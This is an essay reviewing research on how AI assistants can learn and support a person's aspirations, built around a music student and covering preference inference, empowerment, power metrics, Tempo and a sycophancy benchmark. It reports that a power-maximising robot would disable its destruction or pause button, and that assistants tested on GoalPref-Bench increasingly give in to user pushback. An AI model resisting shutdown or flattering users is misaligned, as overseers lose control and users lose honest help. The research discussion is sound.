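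### Narrowing what people can imagine

An assistant can also affect an aspiration by preventing it from forming. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) uses the term "aspirational harm" for cases where AI systems distort or reduce the concepts, images and stories that people use to imagine what they could become. The paper borrows the idea of an affordance from psychology, where a flight of stairs can be climbed by some people but not by someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, which futures a story makes easier to imagine depends on who encounters it. A person may also see a possibility and reject it, so the content of an AI system's output doesn't determine its effect.

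Fazelpour and Magnani distinguish this harm from two more familiar kinds. Allocative harms involve unfair shares of jobs, money or other opportunities. Representational harms involve portraying a group as inferior, or failing to portray it at all. A system that always shows women as caring and never shows men that way might be statistically accurate and even complimentary, but it would make other lives harder for women to imagine.

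Their first case study is a hypothetical careers adviser that encourages girls to enter science and technology. It shows them many successful women, but all of them are resilient types who thrive in male-dominated workplaces. Although the girls see more women in science than before, they see only one way of being a woman scientist.

The second comes from an informal experiment in which Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The pictures added drones, holographic tablets and environmentally friendly buildings, but the girls still wore hijabs. Iranian schoolgirls had recently protested against compulsory hijab laws, and the pictures left out the future they were demanding. Fazelpour and Magnani stress that this was not a systematic audit and that they don't know what caused the pattern.

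The third case study concerns search engines and writing tools that favour dominant explanations of how society works. People who keep encountering the same explanations may come to see existing social arrangements as inevitable, especially if they don't realise that an AI system has shaped what they read. Fazelpour and Magnani cite experiments in which biased AI-written text shifted people's opinions, but those experiments didn't test whether such tools reduce the range of lives people imagine for themselves.

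A limit on one assistant's influence does not easily capture any of this. If the music student never hears of the viola, her taste stays at 0 and there is no change to measure. A designer could use a baseline in which she hears of it from a friend or a film. But Fazelpour and Magnani expect a few companies' models to shape a growing share of films, advertising and other culture. If the films and adverts she would otherwise have seen came from the same models as her assistant, the baseline would have the same gaps, and the assistant's measured influence would be zero.

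## Learning the aspiration from someone who cannot fully state it

Any limit on an assistant's influence relies on an estimate of what the person wants, and a designer can base that estimate only on what the person does or says. Suppose the music student signs up for the guided evenings and then skips every one. She may not care about classical music, or she may care and keep putting it off. If she doesn't care, the assistant should probably leave her alone, but if she is procrastinating, it should help her commit to a date.

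### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that actions alone cannot separate what someone wants from how they err. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, so

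p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows her policy π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because one such planner always produces π, whatever the reward function R is.

All four of these accounts predict that the student will play pop for ten evenings:

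| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Pop scores 2 and classical −1, whatever her training | She picks the best option | Leaving her alone |
| Classical would score 5 after three guided evenings | She keeps putting off the guided evenings | Getting her to start |
| Pop scores −2 and classical 1 | She always picks the worst option | Playing classical |
| Every evening scores 0 | She plays pop regardless | Nothing in particular |

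The last two accounts look silly, but preferring the simplest explanation may not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. By that measure, the third account is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs, and the fourth needs little more than a record of her behaviour. A sensible account would be longer because it would have to specify her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They can't prove that sensible accounts are always more complicated, and call this a conjecture. Still, the choice between the first two accounts matters more to a designer, and simplicity gives no good reason to prefer the true one.

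We might do better by assuming a particular kind of error, such as procrastination. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who divide the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. In its example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 arrives a step after that. Before joining, a person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

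If the benefit is only 20 or 10, she never joins. Without discounting, exercising would be worth 3 in total in the first case and −7 in the second, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she would be better off exercising. If she chose noisily, the frequency of each choice would reveal a bit more. Skalse and Abate prove that even with this information, an observer who knows exactly how she discounts generally can't work out the best policy for her.

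The timing of a student's choices doesn't settle whether she is procrastinating. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) compares two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, while the other gives future payoffs only 80% of their normal weight. With slightly different assumptions about how the hassle of paying varies from day to day, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on any day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid. Similarly, a student who practises only on the night before her lesson may be procrastinating or may have been waiting for a convenient evening. Asking what she would pay to be rid of the task helps, but in one of the paper's examples five periods of such data reveal almost nothing, and twenty are enough only if the analyst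 already knows her long-run discount factor.

A designer therefore has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption", and infer that people share many of them because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The forum post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists several candidates. A designer could specify which mistakes people make, study how their brains produce choices, or assume that what they say mostly agrees with what they do. The assumption about speech is the most practical for the student. If she says on Sunday that she'll start on Monday, and on Tuesday is annoyed that she didn't, the designer can treat not starting as the mistake. Someone else could assume that she merely likes making plans, and no record of her evenings would refute that.

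In the comments, a reader asks whether an AI system could treat the values it learns as "interim", meaning what people want while they are still working out their real values. An aspirant's answers are interim in this sense. Another commenter replies that uncertainty about the utility function might be enough if the system also expects systematic mistakes, but thinks the problem is hard and hasn't been tackled in the literature.

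### What the question contributes to the answer

If the student only lacked facts, she could give an informed answer once she had them. But someone who doesn't yet have a preference may form one in response to the question. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic repeats a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them". The experiments Slovic reviews fit the third umpire's view best.

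Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | 9 chips |

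Participants chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who chose the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when asked for a price. When a later experiment replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Other researchers later eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to give consistent answers, but the student has no comparable feedback on whether she will love Bach. A designer who asks what she would pay for a concert season may get a different ranking from one who asks how she wants to spend Friday evening.

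These experiments show that an answer depends on the question, though not that answering changes what people want afterwards. But making a choice can itself strengthen a preference, and an assistant that stores the student's answer will act on it, perhaps for months. Asking a beginner what she wants is therefore an intervention, and a designer should record the wording of the question along with the answer.

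### Asking the same question again

People can answer even the same question differently the next week. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often this happens when people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

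On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. The models from different sessions agreed less as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Individually trained AI models had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both kinds of stability than for the 147 people above the median on both.

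Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could reflect tiredness or better-formed judgement. To tell these apart, the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. The participants were laypeople judging invented patients over a fortnight, so the percentages may not apply to someone's own aspirations, which could change much more over a year.

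We can still use numbers of this size to decide how much one surprising answer should count. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the student's taste has changed since last month, and that on any occasion she has a 10% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match her taste. If she gives a new answer once, the chance that her taste has really changed is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If she gives the new answer again on another day, the chance rises to 90%, assuming the two answers are independent. If she is repeating her answer from memory, the chance rises much less.

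### Inferring long-term pursuits from a computer screen

Since behaviour and self-report fail in different ways, a designer can use each to correct the other. The fullest current attempt to do this is Tempo, which Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* The user first describes herself by answering twelve questions about her roles, typical weekday, sources of stress, recent changes and what matters to her in areas such as work, health and personal growth, without being asked to list her goals.

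Tempo then takes screenshots as she uses her computer. A privacy filter on her machine deletes any image containing patterns such as credit card numbers or health record identifiers. Another check blocks information that she wouldn't expect the system to use, judging by what she has shared before. For example, it would block a banking login page if the system had no record of her sharing financial information. She can also pause the recording or exclude applications. Tempo stores the screenshots on her computer but sends material to Google's Gemini model for processing. Sapkota and colleagues didn't measure how much the filters removed.

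The model transcribes the remaining images and builds a hierarchy with four levels:

- Operations are things that happen on the screen, such as searching YouTube for classical music.
- Actions are groups of operations with a shared intent. Messaging a friend about football, searching for Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his biography count as one action, although they involve three applications.
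- Activities are groups of actions with a common motive, often spread over several days. The model proposes them and then compares them with the existing list, where it can match, revise or merge them or add new ones.
- Strivings are ongoing pursuits that organise several activities. The model drafts these and then criticises its own draft, for example by asking whether the person could ever finish the pursuit. If she could, it is a project and not a striving.

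When one of the researchers watched classical music on YouTube, Tempo grouped this with food orders and election news as a way of managing homesickness. It then combined managing homesickness with research into a health-monitoring service for family, and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad. The music student might look up the same music because she is trying to learn to listen. The self-description is meant to help with this kind of ambiguity.

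Finally, the user can rewrite a striving or activity, move an activity to a different striving, merge entries or remove them. Tempo includes these edits as instructions in later rounds of inference, and separate code stops the model from overwriting them. Tempo once interpreted a researcher's administrative messages as an effort to gain visibility in the field. The researcher removed that activity, and Tempo reassigned the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings.

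Sapkota and colleagues tested Tempo for a week with 14 people, nearly all of them students or postdoctoral researchers. Participants rated the results from −3 to 3. They also rated the output of two reduced versions, one that lacked the self-description and one that lacked both the self-description and the hierarchy.

| Average rating | Full Tempo | No self-description | No self-description or hierarchy |
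|---|---|---|---|
| Each striving is accurate | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Each striving captures something that matters to me | 1.46 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| All four ratings of individual strivings | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| The set reflects what matters to me, not just what I did | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| All three ratings of the set | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Participants rated 80% of the full system's strivings at 1 or higher for accuracy, compared with 79% for each reduced version, so accuracy doesn't depend much on Tempo's distinctive parts. In a statistical model that adjusted for the number of strivings, the self-description raised the ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points, and the hierarchy raised the ratings of the whole set by 0.72 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but with 14 people their sizes are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the hierarchy runs from 0.10 to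 1.34.

The editing results were clearer. Participants rated editing at 1.82 on average when they could see the hierarchy and 0.85 when they saw only strivings and screenshots. Their ratings for understanding why the system had produced a goal were 2.14 with the hierarchy and 0.00 without it. The two screens also displayed different strivings, so the comparison isn't perfect. Two of the 14 participants preferred the simpler screen.

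Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge that one week is too short to show whether these strivings would stay stable over months. Participants also had only one editing session, so the study didn't test whether edits improve later inferences. Testing this would take a long-term user study, which is also needed to judge an assistant's effects in general.

Tempo also has difficulty with beginners. Its designers instruct the model to replace "wants to" with something the user is actively doing, and to include only goals supported by behaviour. This is reasonable for strivings, but if the student plays pop every evening, her screen contains no evidence that she wants to love Bach. People also pursue much of what they aspire to away from a computer, and several participants said relationships, health and other offline parts of life were central to their goals.

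### Descriptions that make themselves true

A description of someone's aspiration can change the person it describes. One participant said a version of Tempo used "descriptors that I would never use to describe myself if asked" but thought they were worth adopting in future. Others behaved differently because Tempo was monitoring them; one worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp. Several accepted strivings without checking the evidence, and Sapkota and colleagues connect this to the Barnum effect, the tendency to take vague personality descriptions as uniquely about oneself. Participants saw none of the inferences until the end of the week, so the study couldn't show whether people come to resemble their descriptions.

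This could happen to the music student. Suppose her assistant starts 50% confident that she aspires to love Bach. Left to herself, she would play Bach on half her evenings if she had this aspiration and on a tenth of them if she didn't, so each evening she chooses Bach is good evidence of the aspiration. But if the assistant puts Bach on, she may let it play 80% of the time with the aspiration and 70% without it. After three such evenings, the assistant should be about 60% confident. If it wrongly counts them as her own choices, it will be 99% confident. By then she has had three evenings of classical music, which is enough to change her taste, so the assistant's mistaken description of her may have become true.

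Editing gives her a chance to break this loop. If the system shows who chose the recordings, she can trace the claim about Bach back to its evidence, see that the assistant chose them, and delete the claim. But she has to recognise that something is wrong. One participant could tell that a goal was mistaken but didn't know the right one, and wanted the system to suggest alternatives. Suggestions would make editing easier, but they would also add more of the system's ideas to the description.

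An edit can also cause trouble later. Tempo keeps the user's wording until she changes it, which protects her from the model but also preserves what she thought when she wrote it. If the student writes "learning to enjoy symphonies" and later discovers that she mainly loves the viola, the old label will keep shaping how the system interprets new evidence. Sapkota and colleagues suggest asking users to revisit old strivings from time to time, and this should probably be required for aspirations.

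### A procedure for learning an aspiration

Before showing the student any inferences, the designer should ask her to say in her own words what she hopes will change and what has drawn her to it. The assistant can then ask about her circumstances, as Tempo does, and about what she currently listens for in music. It should ask important questions in at least two forms, such as having her choose between options and put a price on each. If the answers conflict, it should keep both. It should also ask whether she would rather it followed the plans she makes in advance or the choices she makes on the night. Her answer supplies a normative assumption that her behaviour can't, though that answer may change too.

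The most useful observations are those that would differ depending on which remaining explanation is true. To find out why she skips the guided evenings, the assistant could offer to book her a free one for the next day. If she doesn't care about the music, she has little reason to accept. If she is procrastinating, she will probably accept, but a refusal to pay for a booking wouldn't mean much, because she may sincerely believe she'll start tomorrow without one. The assistant should record which evenings it suggested and give them much less weight than the ones she chose herself.

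After the first week, her record might look like this:

| Entry | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to enjoy classical music | Her own words, before any suggestions | Keep, with the date and the question |
| Finds it dull at present | Her own words, and one evening that she stopped early | Likely |
| Why she skips guided evenings | She planned three and attended none | Open: indifference or procrastination |
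| What she will come to love in it | None | Blank |
| How she will score it after training | None | Blank |

The software has to leave missing scores blank. If a planner treated the missing score as 0, it would calculate that training can never make classical music better than pop, which she scores at 2. The experiences of similar students can suggest a range of possible scores, but the designer should label these as facts about other people.

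The assistant should ask again when the guided evenings end, when something important changes in her life, or when the explanations still open call for different kinds of help. Asking every night would mostly collect noise and might keep pushing her towards an answer. Each time, she should answer before seeing her previous answer. Unless she asks for a correction, the assistant should replace the old answer only after she gives the same new one on a second day. Her own edits should also have a review date, perhaps three months away, so that a description she has outgrown doesn't stay in force just because she once approved it.

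## Deciding what the assistant does while the aspiration is unsettled

The assistant has to act on Tuesday evening even though the student's record has blanks. It could keep her options open, aim for a good-enough result, behave as a good teacher would, or hold her to what she decided on Sunday. It can follow any of these policies without the missing scores, but each can go wrong.

### Keeping futures open

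An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still try to leave them able to get it. The usual measure of this ability is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity between the person's actions and later states of the world. Engineers use the same quantity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry.

𝔈 = max I(a; s′)

Here a is a sequence of her actions and s′ is a later state. I(a; s′) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about the state. The maximum runs over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results she can bring about.

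Suppose the student can ask for classical or pop. If the assistant always plays what she asks for, she has 1 bit of empowerment over the evening. If it plays the wrong kind 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits, and if it ignores her, she has none. Unlike the value of a menu in Kreps's model, these figures don't depend on how much she might like each option. They also don't depend on her habits, so a student who asks for pop every night has as much empowerment as one who alternates, provided she could have asked for classical.

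Channel capacity is hard to compute in complicated settings, so later researchers looked for substitutes. In 2020, Du and colleagues used the variety of final states that a person could reach by acting at random. In 2024, Myers and colleagues proposed "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how she actually behaves. A neural network can learn to estimate it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code.

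They reasoned that when the next lines of a program are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To train it, they cut off existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, so nobody had to rate its suggestions.

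In tests where another language model played the programmer, one assistant trained this way succeeded more than twice as often as the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues also had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
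| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |

These participants already knew they wanted a program that passed the tests. The same method could backfire for the music student. Her most predictable action is putting on pop, so an assistant that took over her predictable actions would put it on every night. The method might also backfire for beginner programmers, who learn partly by writing routine code.

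Empowerment can also come from influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. If the robot unlocks the switches and blocks the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the goals, she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives her 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore unlock the switches and block her goals. A music app would have the same fault if it offered hundreds of adjustable settings but no way to find a teacher.

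Other people may lose out too. If the assistant books the only practice room for the student every evening, it gives her more options by leaving her neighbours with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which helping a user in this way disempowered a bystander. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell across all the layouts.

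### Counting the goals someone can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead of distinguishable results. They build their measure from four quantities, each designed to meet certain requirements. The exponents below are from their experiment.

| Quantity | Formula | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
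| Goal attainment, V(g) | The probability that she reaches goal g when she pursues it | Allow for mistakes and habits, and mean the same thing for everyone |
| Individual power, W | log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over her possible goals | Treat all goals alike, and prefer reliable ones |
| Everyone's present power, U | −(Σ 2^(−W))^1.1, summed over people | Protect the people with the least power |
| Long-term power | The expected value of Σ γᵗ · Uₜ | Count later power as well as present power |

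Squaring V(g) makes reliability matter. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(2 × 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. The formula for U penalises taking away a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, U is −1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, U falls below −1 however much power the other gains.

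The robot needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people would act if they had each goal, and a model of what their actions would lead to, but it doesn't try to guess what anyone wants. This helps a beginner who can't describe her goal, although someone still has to put it on the list. The robot also maximises "softly", favouring actions with more long-term power without always choosing the one with the most. Heitzig and Potham chose this in case their formulas had missed something important about power.

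The test of the method used a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that useful help can come from the objective alone, at least in a tiny world with a simulated person.

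Their theoretical examples are more informative about aspirations. An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer the student as many concerts as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot allows for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, the best number to offer is about e² − 1, or roughly six, which gives her about 1.1 bits of power. With a hundred concerts, she picks the one she wants only 7% of the time, and her power falls to about −1.1 bits.

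More worryingly, a robot that makes people more powerful has a reason to stay around, so it will generally disable a button that destroys it, and may even disable its pause button if people depend on it heavily. By contrast, on Callard's account, a good mentor's role shrinks as the student improves. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or working against people, which would give it a reason to make them less dependent on it.

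### When the student wants fewer options

Suppose the world is deterministic and the student can reach eight futures. She then has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of both power and empowerment. Serious musical training would take up so much of her youth that only two of those futures, performing and teaching, would remain, leaving her with 1 bit of each. An assistant that maximised either measure would steer her away from the training, even if it was what she wanted.

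Heitzig and Potham don't discuss this objection, but their model suggests a good reply. A future counts only if she can bring it about by choosing it. If the assistant would never let her enrol, she could not become a performer or a teacher, and she would have six futures, or about 2.6 bits. She has all eight futures, or 3 bits, only if the assistant would let her give some of those futures up.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses a robot that receives irreversible orders. It sometimes asks for confirmation, since the person may have given the wrong order, but it eventually obeys. In one example, she makes a mistake 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.96. Asking a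 second time lowers it slightly, because she might also make a mistake while confirming.

This protects a commitment that the student asks for. It doesn't give the assistant a reason to suggest one, or to encourage her when she hesitates. The robot in that example also considers only her present power. A robot that looks further ahead will ask for confirmation more often, because all eight futures stay open to her until she answers.

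The count of eight may also be too high. If she has only a 50% chance of reaching each future without training, her power is log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit, the same as with two certain futures. Training would then not reduce her power, and it might add options that the list of careers leaves out. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure by the influence that an agent can perceive. Suppose the student can choose among eight recordings of a Bach suite but at first can hear only two different styles. Training that let her tell all eight apart would raise her empowerment over an evening's listening from 1 bit to 3. The designer has to decide whether to count differences between recordings alongside differences between careers, and that decision can reverse the result.

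Heitzig and Potham (2026) also mention weighting the possible goals by how likely she is to have them and updating the weights over time. If the two musical futures had 90% of the weight, committing to them would lose only 0.15 bits instead of 2. But the assistant would then be estimating what she wants again, which keeping futures open was supposed to make unnecessary. Even with these weights, committing never counts as a gain when all eight futures are certain to be reachable.

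### Aiming for good enough

The student might be willing to give up some enjoyment to find out about classical music. By her starting scores, ten evenings of pop are worth 20, and three guided evenings plus seven of pop are worth 11. If she says 11 is good enough, the assistant can include the guided evenings without knowing how she will score classical music afterwards.

Some AI researchers have designed agents that work like this. They doubt that anyone can write an objective that would be safe for a very capable system to maximise, so they give the agent a target, or "aspiration", such as an acceptable range for the expected value of some quantity. The agent then repeats these steps:

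- It uses a model of the world to work out which results would still be possible after each action.
- It compares those results with its target and adjusts the target if necessary.
- It looks for actions that also do well on general safety criteria, such as not changing the world too drastically, and picks among them partly at random.
- It revises the target again after seeing what happened.

Suppose the student's target is a total of exactly 11 and she scores the first guided evening at −1, as expected. The other nine evenings need to total 12, which means two more guided evenings and seven of pop. Then a friend takes her to a party that she scores at 5. The remaining eight evenings now need to total only 7, so the assistant schedules three guided evenings instead of two, adding a dull evening to offset her enjoyment of the party. A target range of 11 to 20 would avoid this, but the assistant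 could then meet the target with ten evenings of pop, so the designer would have to add a second target for the number of guided evenings.

A target of this kind, like a person's aspiration, can guide action without requiring anyone to maximise anything, and it can change along the way. But the agent revises its target because of good or bad luck, or because some results have become impossible, while an aspirant revises hers because she understands the music better. The agent also needs a quantity it can predict, but the aspirant may not yet know what to measure, and she may reach every target and still not care about Bach.

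Targets are better suited to limiting what a person gives up to pursue an aspiration. The student can say how many evenings and how much money she is willing to put into finding out, and how much boredom she is willing to tolerate. The assistant can stay within those limits and doesn't have to treat reaching them as success.

### Following the standards of a role

People often help one another without a theory of whose preferences should count, and Carroll and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on a similar idea, proposing that an AI system should follow the standards of its role and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant.

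On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When she faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps her understand them and doesn't claim to know which is best. It lets her values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them.

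According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers already do something like this, though they describe their work as learning human preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each answer is, rather than which one they would personally like to receive. Developers could similarly ask whether an answer is what a good teacher would say.

But the help a student gets depends on the role the assistant takes. Suppose she enjoys the cello suites and wants to skip everything else on the course. A librarian would find her more cello suites. A coach would ask whether this fits the plan she made. A teacher might insist that she hear one opera first, because the teacher knows something about music that she doesn't. An aspirant probably needs a teacher at least some of the time, since the other two rely more on what she can already ask for.

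But we let human teachers insist on things partly because their power is limited. They see a pupil for perhaps an hour a week, other adults can observe them, and the pupil can change teachers. An AI system may be available all evening and teach millions of people the same canon. Holding it to the same standards as human teachers would therefore give it more influence than any teacher has, so a designer might also need to limit its total influence.

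Somebody also has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on them, which is appealing but leaves a lot to work out. They warn against simply counting votes, because if most of the people rating a system don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, the system will learn to ignore it too. Their alternatives include giving more weight to the people most affected and giving some groups a veto, as copyright holders might have over stories that copy their work.

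To decide how a music-teaching assistant should behave, it would be better to ask music teachers and people who have tried to learn, including those who gave up, since they know what bad encouragement is like. A vote among all the users of a streaming service would mostly reflect people who want background music. The company that sells the subscriptions should have a say in what is feasible, but it shouldn't decide alone when a student has had enough lessons.

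### Holding someone to an earlier decision

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

If the assistant refuses, it overrides what Alice wants now, but if it obeys, her earlier request was useless, because she made it for exactly this situation. Always siding with the earlier Alice would also amount to following the initial reward objective, which can lock people into preferences they have outgrown.

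The right response depends partly on whether Alice has changed her mind or is just hungry. A notice period can help distinguish the two. Suppose the music student has booked three guided evenings and can cancel them a day ahead but not on the night. As before, she gives future evenings 40% of their normal weight. She is playing pop tonight, and the first guided evening is tomorrow.

| What she expects | Keep tomorrow's booking | Move it back a day | Cancel the course |
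|---|---|---|---|
| She will come to score classical music at 5 | 2 + 0.4 × 27 = 12.8 | 2 + 0.4 × 24 = 11.6 | 2 + 0.4 × 18 = 9.2 |
| Her score will stay at −1 | 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.6 | 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.6 | 2 + 0.4 × 18 = 9.2 |

If she is only prone to procrastination, she keeps the booking, because the boredom is still a day away. If she has concluded that the course won't work, she cancels it. The assistant doesn't have to know which is true. By the same rule, Alice could order fast food for tomorrow but not for tonight.

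The assistant should also record why the person made the commitment. Alice wanted to avoid fast food because of a health problem, so if her doctor tells her the problem has cleared up, the assistant has much less reason to refuse. Similarly, the student might have booked the course to prepare for an exam that the school has since cancelled.

Commitments are more useful when people can predict how the assistant will apply them. In both versions of their theory, Heitzig and Potham find that their robot will generally commit itself in advance, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A rule about notice lets the student arrange her week, which she couldn't do if the assistant decided each night how seriously to take her.

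In the second half of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues suppose that her assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start. A period of notice doesn't solve this problem, because she would now be happy to order fast food a day ahead.

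In Alice's case, the earlier request deserves more weight, because the assistant helped to bring about the later one. But the assistant shouldn't be the judge of that. Alice could name a friend or a doctor when she makes the commitment. If she wants to end it after many conversations with the assistant about food, the assistant could refer her to that person.

### Matching the policy to the occasion

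It is the second guided evening. The student is tired and asks for pop. The four policies lead to different responses:

| Policy | What the assistant does tonight | When it suits her | When it fails her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep futures open | Plays pop and keeps her place on the course | She can't yet say what she wants, and waiting costs little | She needs to give up some options to get anywhere |
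| Aim for good enough | Plays pop if the remaining guided evenings still fit within her limits | She is trying something out and knows what she is willing to spend | It treats meeting the target as proof that she has learned to care |
| Follow a role | As a teacher, asks what bored her and offers a shorter piece | The help lasts for months and depends on judgement | The standards suit whoever wrote them better than they suit her |
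| Hold her to her decision | Plays Bach, and reminds her that she can cancel tomorrow's session | She expected to be tempted and asked for help | She has really changed her mind, or the assistant changed it for her |

For the ten evenings, a limit on losses and a commitment with a day's notice would probably be enough, because she risks only 9 points, can stop early and sets the terms herself. If she goes on to study for months, a teacher's standards matter more, because she will keep running into questions that her first instructions didn't cover. A good teacher also uses the other policies at times, by letting a pupil try several instruments, setting a modest target for the week or reminding her of a promise, so the teacher's role is a sensible default when the policies conflict.

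Leaving her job for a conservatory is different because she may not be able to go back. Before she decides, the assistant should work hardest to keep her options open. It could help her arrange a trial term or ask her employer for leave. If she decides to go, it should ask her to confirm and then help her enrol, even though she will have fewer options afterwards.

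## Measuring the assistant's long-term effect on the person

Suppose that after a year with her assistant, the student goes to a concert every week. She might have formed the habit without it, or she might go only because it books the tickets. To show that the assistant helped, a designer would need evidence that she progressed further toward her aspiration than similar people without one, and that she kept going after the assistant was removed. The outcome should also be good by the standards she had at the start, not only those she has now. Nobody seems to have gathered all of this evidence for anyone's aspiration yet, but researchers have recently gathered parts of it.

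### Tests on language models

The easiest thing to test is whether an assistant keeps supporting a long-term goal when the user pushes back. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench to test this. The benchmark has 250 scenarios in which someone's long-term goal conflicts with what they want right now, such as wanting to avoid injury but preferring extreme workouts. One language model played an assistant whose job was to help with the goal. Another played a user who rejected its advice for ten rounds, asking for shortcuts and reassurance. After each round, a third model judged whether the assistant had given in.

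The odds of giving in rose by about 40% with each round. Adding a short profile of the user made no measurable difference. But when the user's objections drew heavily on personal experiences and feelings, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections.

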